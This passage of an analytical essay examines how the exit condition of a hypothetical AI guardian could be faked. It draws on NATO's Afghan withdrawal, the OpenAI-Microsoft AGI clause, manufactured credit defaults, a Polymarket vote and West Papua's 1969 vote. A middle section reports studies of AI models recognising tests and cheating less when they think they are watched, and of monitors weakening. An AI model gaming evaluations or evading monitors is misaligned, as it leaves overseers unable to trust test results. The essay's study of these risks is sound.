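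Another difficulty is that political leaders had called the transition "irreversible". If the Taliban believed them, they had no need to persuade anyone, and a commander might have rested his fighters only to save them for later. Fetzer and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out that the Taliban held back to speed up the logistics of withdrawal, whatever NATO believed. Calm is poor evidence of safety in all these cases, but the Taliban engineered a trigger only if their restraint helped cause the exit or influenced its timing.

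Two other withdrawals followed a similar pattern. Insurgent attacks declined after the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to leave Afghanistan, then resumed once its troops had gone. In Iraq, violence fell sharply while American troops were handing over control, then surged again around their final departure in 2011. But at least 115 foreign occupations have ended since 1960, so two matching cases are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. As the last NATO troops were leaving Afghanistan in 2021, Fetzer and his co-authors noted in a VoxEU article that more than 26 Afghan outposts and bases had surrendered in May alone. The Taliban took Kabul that August.

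### Differences between NATO and a guardian

Afghanistan is evidence only that an armed group can hold back while a departing power watches, and that officials who want to leave may take the calm as success. Several features of an AI guardianship would change the outcome, some for the better.

NATO was under pressure to leave because its soldiers were dying and its voters were tired of the war. A board that insisted on 99% confidence and understood pooling would not let the guardian leave with a 30% chance of danger remaining. Lying low would work only if the board mistook calm for evidence of safety, or if its governments grew impatient enough to act as NATO's did. A guardian with access to every large computing centre would also know far more about its opponents than NATO did, although under the treaty the board has to make the judgement.

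Other differences make safety easier to fake with AI. The Taliban had to give up attacks they wanted to make, whereas a firm with a secret AI project gives up little by keeping quiet, since it wants secrecy anyway. Violence in Afghanistan was both the sign of danger and the harm itself. But a dangerous AI system may cause no harm until someone uses it, so a lack of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety.

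NATO also left hundreds of districts at different times, so researchers could compare them and detect the pattern. A guardian would leave the whole world in a single exit, so researchers would have nothing to compare it with, and evidence that safety had been faked would emerge only after the guardian had gone.

### How much a passed test proves

Bayes' rule shows how faking weakens the evidence from a test. Suppose the board starts with a belief of 0.5 that the world is safe. It runs a test that a safe world passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe world passes by mistake with probability 0.10. After a pass, the probability that the world is safe is

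(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that fakers can make an unsafe world pass with probability 0.90. The same pass gives

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 0.51

The board has learned almost nothing from the passing result, because an unsafe world would have been almost as likely to pass. The board never sees what would have happened in that world. The result it does see looks the same whether or not it was faked, and a safe world is just as likely to pass as before.

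In practice the board would not know whether anyone was faking. The table varies the chance that someone is faking if the world is unsafe, and keeps the other figures the same.

| Chance of fakers | Chance that an unsafe world passes | Belief in safety after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.51 |

A board that needs 99% confidence cannot certify on any row. To go from 50% to 99% confidence after one passed test, it would need a test that an unsafe world passes less than 1% of the time. Even if the test itself made no errors, the board would have to be about 99% sure that nobody was faking the result. At that standard, it needs to know as much about the people who supply the evidence as about the technology.

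Repeating the test helps if nobody is cheating. Three independent passes would then raise the board's confidence from 0.5 to above 99%. If fakers were certainly at work, the board would need about 85 passes to reach the same confidence, and those passes would not really be independent, because a trick that works once will probably work again.

### "AI alignment is solved"

A mandate might state its safety condition as "AI alignment is solved". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. A board could certify a bridge by inspecting it, but to certify alignment it would have to infer how AI systems will behave in use from how they behave in tests, and that inference is becoming less reliable.

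The press release for the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP), says that some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports signs of it in the internal activity of all six open models studied, which a simple statistical classifier could use to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this recognition, so a board that read only the answers would usually miss it. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test.

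Some recent AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a board had allowed cheating in up to 10% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would have passed only when the instructions mentioned the benchmark.

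Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six AI models at OpenAI, and all six did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its behaviour a great deal, for the better if the description was right and for the worse if it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the sentence added in that experiment revealed part of the purpose. Together, the two results suggest that a test score can err in either direction, by an amount that depends on what the AI system thinks the test is for.

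*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models, in part to find out whether their apparent awareness of being evaluated is genuine or only a reaction to the format of test questions. It concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measure.

A board would also want to know how AI systems behave once people are using them. It would depend on monitors, which watch a system's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in its December post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. For example, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In the paper behind that post, *Evidence &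 Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state that alignment is not solved and that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. If monitors miss more, fewer incidents will be recorded without the world becoming safer.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems. But the experts disagreed about how much weight to give staged scenarios that tempt an AI system to misbehave, and a safety board would probably rely most on this kind of evidence.

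A guardian's own rules would make the problem harder. They forbid anyone to build an AI system more capable than the guardian, so nobody could test the control method on the systems it is meant for, and the board would have to extrapolate from weaker ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations with a recent model, but no such conversations would exist for a forbidden class of systems.

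### Deception by an AI model and by its developer

If an AI system behaves better in tests than in use, its developer may be as mistaken about its safety as the board. The developer submits the results in good faith, the board certifies them and the guardian leaves. This is a false exit, but nobody has engineered the trigger unless the AI system behaved well in order to remove the guardian, in which case the system itself would be the faction. The studies above offer little evidence that AI systems make such ambitious plans. They mostly concern shortcuts on tasks and reactions to safety warnings.

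A developer can deceive the board even if its AI system is honest, because the developer usually decides which version to submit, which tests to run and which results to report. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated the examples. A dishonest developer could deliberately choose the method that produces the 0.2% figure, though an honest one might also arrive at it by accident.

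Even a transparent developer can leave out the figure that a board needs. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic disclosed that awareness of being tested had shaped some choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made the model behave. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a board with only this report could not correct the test scores for this effect.

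The hardest case to prosecute lies between the two. A firm notices that its AI system behaves better in tests, realises that the board has not noticed, and says nothing. Although the firm has not forged anything, it has still faked the achievement of safety if it keeps quiet in order to gain from the guardian's exit, and the only proof might be in its private messages.

The two kinds of deception need different investigators. Researchers who can examine an AI system's internal activity may discover that it treats tests differently, but they will learn nothing useful if the developer has given them a different system from the one it plans to use. Auditors who interview staff and read internal records may catch a deceptive developer, but not an AI system that has deceived the staff too. A board could not solve the problem by asking developers in another country to repeat the tests, because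 both sets of results might have the same flaw. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near American levels.

### Manufacturing danger to keep the guardian

The treaty's early leader in AI gains if the guardian's mandate ends early, but rivals that are catching up gain from every year the guardian stays. If people find a reliable control method in year ten, those rivals have a reason to make it look unreliable.

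This could work because, in the signalling model, one attack in the first period is enough to convince NATO that the Taliban are strong, and NATO then stays. A single incident can undo the years of calm needed to persuade anyone. A third party that wanted NATO to remain could therefore have staged an attack and let the Taliban take the blame.

By the same arithmetic, failing the honest test lowers the board's belief in safety from 0.5 to about 0.05. If saboteurs can make a safe world fail 80% of the time, a failure lowers that belief only to 0.47, because safe and unsafe worlds fail at almost the same rate. With one test a year, a safe world would then wait five years on average for a pass, instead of about one.

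A single accident can lead careful people to pause important work. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was outside their task, and it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, says that AISI had tightened its security and could now resume most of its testing. The pause was a sensible response to a real accident. But a saboteur able to stage a similar incident might hope to cause a similar delay, during which a safety board would receive no new results from the paused tests.

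Sabotage might not require an incident. Hsu and Arnesen's six models looked less safe in tests than they were in use, so a rival who influenced the choice of tests could pick the ones that make a sound method look worst. The rival could defend this as caution, and many honest scientists would agree.

Keeping the guardian a year too long does much less harm than ending its mandate before it is safe, so a board should worry more about faked safety than about faked danger. But a rival that delays the exit once by faking danger can try again the next year, and repeated short delays could keep the guardian in office indefinitely. Staged accidents also make real warnings easier to dismiss. Once the board has caught one state staging an accident, a faction that wants the guardian gone can blame the next genuine accident on its rivals, and the board will have some reason to believe it.

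## Contract triggers that were disputed or manufactured

A faction can engineer a trigger without false evidence. Commercial contracts are the best record of how this happens, because businesses often make large payments depend on whether a stated event has occurred, and someone usually profits if it has.

People can corrupt a trigger in three ways. They can fake the event to deceive the certifier, as a firm would by sending forged test results to the treaty's safety board. They can cause a hollow event, which really happens but lacks the meaning the rule's drafters assumed it would have. For example, a firm might develop a control method that meets all the board's written criteria but fails on anything outside the board's tests. Or they can capture the certifier, who then declares the trigger met whatever the evidence shows. Better evidence helps mainly against fakes. Checking the hollow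 method more carefully would only confirm that it met the criteria, and a captured board would ignore the results.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI would license only "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft's rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained it.

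OpenAI therefore stood to gain from the trigger, and its own board would certify it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column written before the clause ended, suggests that the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019. It looked less easy as AI systems improved and Microsoft's investment grew to $13 billion. By then, a decision by six people could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology it was paying for.

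In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI. According to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The $100 billion profit test shifted the advantage to Microsoft. OpenAI had never made a profit and was heading for about $4 billion of revenue in 2024, so Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concludes that the partnership would last "basically forever". Microsoft collected 20% of that revenue, or about $800 million a year. The test was also less objective than it looks, because someone would have had to judge whether a system was able to generate the profit. It had little to do with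 the charter's definition of AGI, since a system could outperform people at most valuable work long before it earned $100 billion.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise continue until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

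OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, but less now depended on the outcome. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had traded its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which it was struggling to provide anyway, for certainty and long-term access. The panel could reject a false declaration, but it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, because it only verified declarations that OpenAI made.

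The two chief executives continued to describe AGI in ways that suited their companies. Late in 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed such milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10%. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public. If so, reaching AGI would have ended payments from OpenAI to Microsoft and released money from Amazon to OpenAI.

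In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed, but in April they removed the trigger. Under the new terms that OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays the revenue share until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early if AGI was declared. In return, Microsoft accepted the cap and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider.

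Nobody ever declared AGI under the clause, so no trigger was manufactured, but the clause is good evidence of what happens when a vague condition carries a large reward. Within seven years the parties tried a decision by a board with a stake in the outcome, a numerical threshold and a panel, and then settled on fixed dates. They could keep revising the clause because only two parties had to agree and both stood to lose from a long dispute. The forty states in the hypothetical treaty would find it much harder to rewrite a clause after its flaws appeared, and the strongest states might want to keep those flaws.

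### What GPT-6 Astra would have meant under the clause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when the clause had been gone for a little over four months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Some headlines presented this as an official declaration, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI.

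Most accounts of the briefing describe a weaker claim. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave the wording as "I think we're there". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not call it AGI either. The clearest evidence is an exchange that Siegler (2026) quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

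The consequences of a formal declaration would have depended on which version of the clause was in force:

| Version of the clause | Who or what would have decided | What Microsoft would have lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit board | Six OpenAI directors | Its licence to any system the board counted as AGI |
| 2023 profit test | Astra's ability to generate about $100 billion | Its licence, but only if Astra met the test |
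| October 2025 terms | An independent panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | The revenue share, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
| April 2026 terms | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's opinion would not have been enough to start the process. If OpenAI had then declared AGI, the panel would have had to apply a definition that the companies had not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have met it. The panel would probably have asked for evidence on "economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's own test for this is GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left it out.

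A verified declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, shortly before OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that "Welcome to the AGI era" has a commercial use even without the clause, because it may impress investors. But Brockman's remark no longer costs Microsoft anything, so Microsoft has no reason to contest it. The designers of a guardian's mandate cannot calm a dispute by removing the declaration's consequences, because the declaration ends the guardian's authority.

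### Manufactured defaults

The clearest hollow events come from credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays the buyer if the company misses a debt payment. A missed payment is easy to verify, and the people who wrote these contracts assumed a company would miss one only when it was in financial trouble.

In 2013 GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps on Codere, a Spanish gambling company that badly needed money. GSO offered Codere a loan if it paid the interest on some of its bonds a few days late, and Codere agreed. The industry committee that rules on such events found that the late payment was a default, so the sellers of the swaps had to pay. Codere got its loan, and press reports put GSO's gain at around $15 million.

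GSO tried a similar arrangement with the American housebuilder Hovnanian in 2018. It offered cheap refinancing, and Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds held by one of its own subsidiaries. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, and no outside lender would lose anything from the default. The refinancing also created new long-term bonds with an interest rate so low that they would trade at a low price even if the company was healthy. The low price would increase the payout on swaps, which pay the difference between a bond's face value and its market price after a default.

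An invented example shows why both sides accept such a deal. Suppose a fund holds swaps on $300 million of debt, and the cheapest bond that counts is worth 70% of its face value after the default. The fund receives

300 × (1 − 0.70) = $90 million

If missing the payment costs the company $5 million, any inducement between $5 million and $90 million leaves both the fund and the company better off. If the company also issues a bond that trades at 50%, the payout rises to $150 million, which leaves more for the two to share. The sellers pay for the whole gain, though they have no part in the bargain. If a guardian's exit were engineered, the people who had relied on it would likewise bear the loss from a deal they had no part in.

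Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued to stop the plan. In April 2018 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, warned that manufactured defaults might count as market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment on May 1, but the parties settled at the end of the month and Hovnanian paid within the grace period, so the swaps never paid out.

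The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard contracts, amended them in July 2019. Under the amendment, a missed payment counts as a default only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. ISDA also changed how bonds that a company issues far below face value affect the payout, which reduced the reward for issuing them.

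The amendment would probably have excluded Hovnanian's missed payment. Codere's late payment is harder to judge. GSO arranged it, but Codere accepted the terms because it was short of money, so a lawyer could argue that the default resulted indirectly from its financial condition. For swaps, a committee of ten dealers and five investors settles such arguments, and these firms may trade the contracts they rule on. ISDA made it harder to profit from a manufactured default by giving the committee more discretion, but that also increases the incentive to capture the committee. A guardian's mandate that required a genuine cause for termination would face the same trade-off.

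The amendment also does nothing about a default that is genuine but deliberately caused. In 2017 the hedge fund Aurelius accused Windstream, an American telephone company, of having broken the terms of its bonds in 2015. A judge agreed in February 2019, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy within days. Many people in the market believed that Aurelius also held swaps that would pay if Windstream failed. Windstream's finances did deteriorate, so the default would pass ISDA's test whatever Aurelius's motive was. A laboratory that finds a real control method and publishes it when that suits its plans would pass a similar test of whether the method was real.

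### The Polymarket vote on a Ukraine minerals deal

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, pays winners only after someone decides what happened. For many bets, anyone may propose a result and back it with a deposit. If others keep disputing the result, the decision passes to holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they have committed. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and the others can lose a small part of their holding.

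In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The two governments did not sign a deal until April 30, yet the token holders voted "yes" in the last week of March, and those who had bet "yes" collected. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because, in its view, the market itself had not failed.

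Press reports said that one large holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. These figures came from people on social media who had traced the accounts, and they do not show that one person decided the result. A holder with 25% of the votes would still need a third of the remaining votes to reach even a bare majority. Some voters may have thought "yes" was correct, since Ukrainian officials had said in late February that the terms were agreed, before a public quarrel at the White House stopped the signing. Others may have expected "yes" to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty.

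That last possibility would let a minority capture a certifier without bribing anyone. The penalty is meant to encourage honesty, on the assumption that each voter expects the others to vote for the truth. But once voters expect a large holder to prevail, the penalty encourages them to vote with that holder. A safety board could face a milder version of this problem if its members feared that dissent would hurt their careers, though nine scientists who must give reasons in public are easier to hold accountable than anonymous voters.

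UMA's design also relies on its voters holding tokens that will lose their value if voters often approve false results and people stop using the system. This restrains a voter only while the expected loss on the tokens is larger than the gain from a false result. No certifier could put up a stake as large as the power that a guardian's exit would release. In the illustrative model of a faction's incentives, the faction's share of power rises from 0.1 to 0.5 of a total worth 100, so a successful exit is worth 40. If the votes of five scientists were enough to certify safety and guaranteed the exit, the faction could offer each of them almost 8 and still gain, and that is more than most people's reputations are worth to them.

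### Wind speeds and assessed losses

Reuters contrasts the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of rare disasters. Investors receive a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money to the insurer if a disaster meets the bond's trigger. Early agreements were often vague, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bonds covered. Many later bonds pay out based on something outsiders can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place.

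A bond that pays on assessed losses matches its purpose closely, because the insurer receives money when it has lost money. But the losses take months or years to tally, and the insurer supplies most of the figures. It also has less reason to resist inflated claims once the bondholders are paying. A bond that pays on wind speed avoids these problems, because neither side can easily dispute a wind speed reading and the money can arrive within weeks.

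The measurement can still fail to reflect what people care about. Jamaica had a $150 million bond that paid if the air pressure at a hurricane's centre, a sign of its strength, fell low enough within set areas around the island. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage there in July 2024, but the pressure in those areas stayed too high and the bond paid nothing. When the stronger Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, Jamaica received the full amount. Mexico saw the opposite error in 2015, when Hurricane Patricia, one of the strongest storms on record, came ashore on a thinly populated coast. It did much less damage than forecasters feared, but Mexico's bond paid half of its $100 million.

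In a guardian's mandate, an error like Jamaica's would produce an overstay, because the trigger would not fire even though the purpose had been achieved. An error like Mexico's would produce a false exit. For example, if the treaty's safety clause required five years without a serious AI accident, the board could easily check the condition, but a dangerous group could satisfy it by waiting.

People can also fake objective measurements if they can reach the instrument. Two Colorado ranchers admitted tampering with rain gauges to collect federal drought insurance, and in 2024 they agreed to pay $6.6 million. Hurricanes are a safer trigger for a bond because nobody can cause them and a weather agency with no stake in the bond usually measures them. Drug companies get a similar benefit when they make part of a takeover's price depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug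 by a certain date. The agency does not work for the buyer or the seller, and its decision serves many other purposes.

This difference explains why two industries reacted to abuse in opposite ways. Catastrophe bonds moved towards measured triggers because the main dispute was over how much a real storm had cost. Credit default swaps already had a simple, measurable trigger, and ISDA added a judgement about causes because a company can miss a payment on purpose. A guardian's triggers are more like the missed payment than the storm, because people write the safety reports, cast the votes and prepare for the dates. Making a trigger more precise would therefore mainly shift a faction's effort from persuading the certifier to satisfying the rule's literal terms.

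### Institutions that outlast the contract

The contracts in these disputes operated within working legal systems, which helped in the Hovnanian case. When Solus asked a federal judge in New York to block the refinancing in January 2018, the judge refused, partly because money could compensate Solus later if it proved its case. Three months later the regulator issued its warning. The parties then settled, and ISDA amended its contracts the next year. ISDA had not rewritten them after Codere, so correcting the flaw took six years and a second case. The delay cost the sellers money, but it did not weaken the courts, the regulator or ISDA.

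A false exit could remove the institutions needed to correct it. If a firm used forged results to end the guardian's mandate and then seized power, a court might rule the certificate invalid, but the firm would by then control the forces needed to enforce the ruling. The forty states also could not learn from a first case and write a better treaty for the second. Contracts are therefore good evidence of how people will attack a trigger, but much weaker evidence that anyone could repair the damage.

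The parties to a contract also watch it more closely than most people would watch an AI guardian's mandate. Solus noticed the Hovnanian plan because it stood to lose a lot of money, and it could afford lawyers. The losses from a false exit would fall on billions of people, most of whom would have no access to the board's evidence and little reason to study it. Rival states and firms would have access and a reason to study the evidence, but some of them might want the same exit.

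## Staging a vote to end the mandate

The vote clause of the invented treaty lets two thirds of the voters across the forty states end the guardian's mandate. Later evidence can show that a safety board was wrong about a control method. It cannot show in the same way that the voters were wrong, because the clause depends only on what they want. The result is therefore only as good as the procedure behind it, and a faction that would lose an honest referendum can corrupt that procedure at several points:

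- who may vote, by striking opponents off the register or adding supporters who do not exist
- the question and the date, by wording the ballot to favour one answer or holding the vote just after the guardian has made an unpopular decision
- what voters hear, by spreading false claims or silencing the other side
- whether voters are free, by threatening or paying them
- the count, by choosing the people who declare the result

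The guardian has no authority over domestic politics, so each of the forty governments would probably run the vote on its own territory.

### The New York Agreement

A vote held in 1969 in the western half of New Guinea went wrong at each of these points, although the United Nations was involved from the start. When the Dutch gave up their East Indian colony in 1949, they kept this territory, home to the Papuans. Indonesia claimed it as part of the same colony, and in December 1961 President Sukarno ordered a mobilisation to take it by force. The United States feared that Indonesia would join the Soviet bloc and pressed the Dutch to compromise. Saltford (2012), in *United Nations Involvement with the Act of Self-Determination in West Irian*, quotes an American official who wrote in February 1962 that an Indonesian promise of a later plebiscite was "the essential face-saving device" for the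 Dutch. The same official could not blame the Dutch for doubting that the plebiscite would be genuine.

Indonesia and the Netherlands signed the New York Agreement on August 15, 1962, after negotiations in which no Papuans took part. Under the agreement, a temporary UN administration would govern the territory for at least seven months and then hand it to Indonesia. The Papuans would decide before the end of 1969 whether to "remain with Indonesia" or "sever their ties" with it. All adult residents would be eligible to take part, the procedure would follow "international practice", and the inhabitants would have freedom of speech, movement and assembly.

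But the agreement made Indonesia responsible for the arrangements, and a UN representative would only "advise, assist and participate", so the state with the most to gain from one answer would run the vote. The question was also slanted. Musgrave points out in *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua* that the word "remain" implied that the territory already belonged to Indonesia, whereas the UN General Assembly had listed it in 1960 as a separate territory that did not yet govern itself.

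The UN administration left on May 1, 1963, as soon as the minimum period ended. Three days later Indonesia banned all existing Papuan parties. Some UN experts were supposed to stay on to help prepare the vote, but according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General regarding the act of self-determination in West Irian* (1969), Indonesia never agreed to admit them. The UN did not return until August 1968.

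### The Act of Free Choice

The new UN representative was Fernando Ortiz Sanz, a Bolivian diplomat. The UN had planned to send up to 50 staff, but Indonesia objected and he ended up with 16, including administrators. The UN sent more than a thousand people to organise the 1999 referendum in East Timor, a much smaller territory. Ortiz Sanz suggested direct voting in some towns and collective consultation elsewhere. Indonesia rejected this and chose instead to enlarge the eight regional councils, whose members it had appointed, and ask each council for a collective decision.

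Indonesia said that approved organisations would supply some of the new members, existing councillors would select tribal chiefs, and the people would elect the rest. UN officials saw only 195 of the 1,022 delegates being chosen. The Australian journalist Hugh Lunn watched one of these elections, in Biak. A group of Indonesians walked into a silent crowd and picked out six men they had chosen beforehand, and soldiers arrested three Papuans who held up placards demanding a plebiscite. When a reporter appealed to Ortiz Sanz, he replied that he was there only to observe.

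The authorities kept the delegates under guard for several weeks before the vote. Some delegates later said an Indonesian general had threatened and bribed them, and one said those chosen to speak had to rehearse their speeches. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute that obtains declassified American records, 6,000 to 10,000 Indonesian troops were in the territory at the time.

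The first council met in Merauke on July 14, 1969. Indonesian officials told its 175 members why they should stay with Indonesia, and 20 of the members then gave almost identical speeches in favour. The chairman, a government official, asked the other 155 to stand if they agreed, and they all did. The other seven councils reached the same decision by August 2, without a dissenting vote. Saltford counts 1,022 delegates across the eight councils and the UN report counts 1,026, out of a population of about 800,000.

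Foreign officials believed that most Papuans favoured independence, though nobody had polled them. In July 1969 the American ambassador reported that "possibly 85 to 90%" sympathised with the independence movement, and members of Ortiz Sanz's own team privately put the figure at 95%. The ambassador had little reason to exaggerate, since the American government was content for Indonesia to keep the territory.

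The unanimity was evidence against the vote's legitimacy. Even if 99% of Papuans had wanted to join Indonesia, the chance that 1,022 randomly chosen delegates, voting freely, would all vote to join was 0.99 to the power of 1,022, or about one in 29,000. A senior UN official seems to have noticed the problem. Saltford cites an Indonesian diplomat's recollection that the official confidentially urged Indonesia to record some negative votes to make the outcome look legitimate.

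### The General Assembly's response

In his November 1969 report to the General Assembly, Ortiz Sanz expressed reservations about how Indonesia had respected the Papuans' political freedoms, but concluded that an act of free choice had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice". The agreement had required it to follow international practice. He also wrote that more than half of the 179 petitions he received had supported Indonesia, but Saltford found a list of 156 of them in the UN archives, and 95 were against Indonesia. In June, Ortiz Sanz had offered to show Indonesia's representative the controversial parts of his report in advance.

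Ghana and several other African states called for a proper vote to be held in 1975. The Assembly rejected their amendment by 60 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions, and then voted by 84 to none, with 30 abstentions, to "take note" of the reports. That was enough to end the matter, although the Assembly had not declared that the earlier vote was free.

The General Assembly was the closest the agreement came to having a certifier, but few of its members wanted to examine the vote closely. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon not to raise the subject on a visit to Indonesia that July. The Netherlands, Australia and Britain privately lobbied other governments that seemed likely to object. These governments all knew enough to reject the result but preferred good relations with Indonesia, so Indonesia did not have to deceive them.

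An event with the right name had taken place before the deadline, and other states treated the condition as met, even though the Papuans had not made the choice that the condition was meant to give them.

### Indonesia's case for the method

Indonesia defended the method on practical grounds. Its report to the UN described rugged terrain, poor communications and a low level of development outside a few coastal towns. In the 1950s, about half of the population still lived beyond the reach of the Dutch administration. Indonesia's foreign minister, Adam Malik, said the Papuans could not expect a voting procedure that the people of Java and Sumatra did not yet have. Ortiz Sanz also thought that one person, one vote was impossible in parts of the territory, and 30 years later he still said it had been the most democratic method possible in the circumstances.

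Indonesia also relied on the text of the agreement, which mentions *musyawarah*, an Indonesian practice of consultation aimed at consensus, but not a referendum or a plebiscite. The regional councils had accepted Indonesia's proposed method.

The practical argument has some force for the remote highlands, but much less for the towns. In 1961 the Dutch held elections in the more developed areas for 16 of the 28 seats on a council for the whole territory, and Ortiz Sanz's mixed method would have been similar. Difficult terrain also does not explain why the authorities isolated the delegates or arrested people with placards. Musgrave replies to the argument from the text that *musyawarah* appears only in a clause about consulting the councils on procedure, and that another clause of the same article makes all adults eligible to take part in the decision itself.

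Indonesia also has an argument that does not depend on the vote. The *Note verbale dated 29 September 2008* from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations calls the Act of Free Choice "valid, legal and irrevocable", but it also argues that a new state inherits the whole territory of the former colony, and that Indonesia's declaration of independence in 1945 was already an act of self-determination for everyone in it. If that is right, the Papuans had nothing left to decide in 1969. Musgrave answers that Indonesia accepted their separate right to decide when it signed the New York Agreement. Even so, the argument helps explain Indonesia's conduct, because a government that thinks a question is already settled has little reason to risk an honest vote on it. A state that had never accepted the guardian's authority might treat a termination referendum the same way.

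### How far the comparison goes

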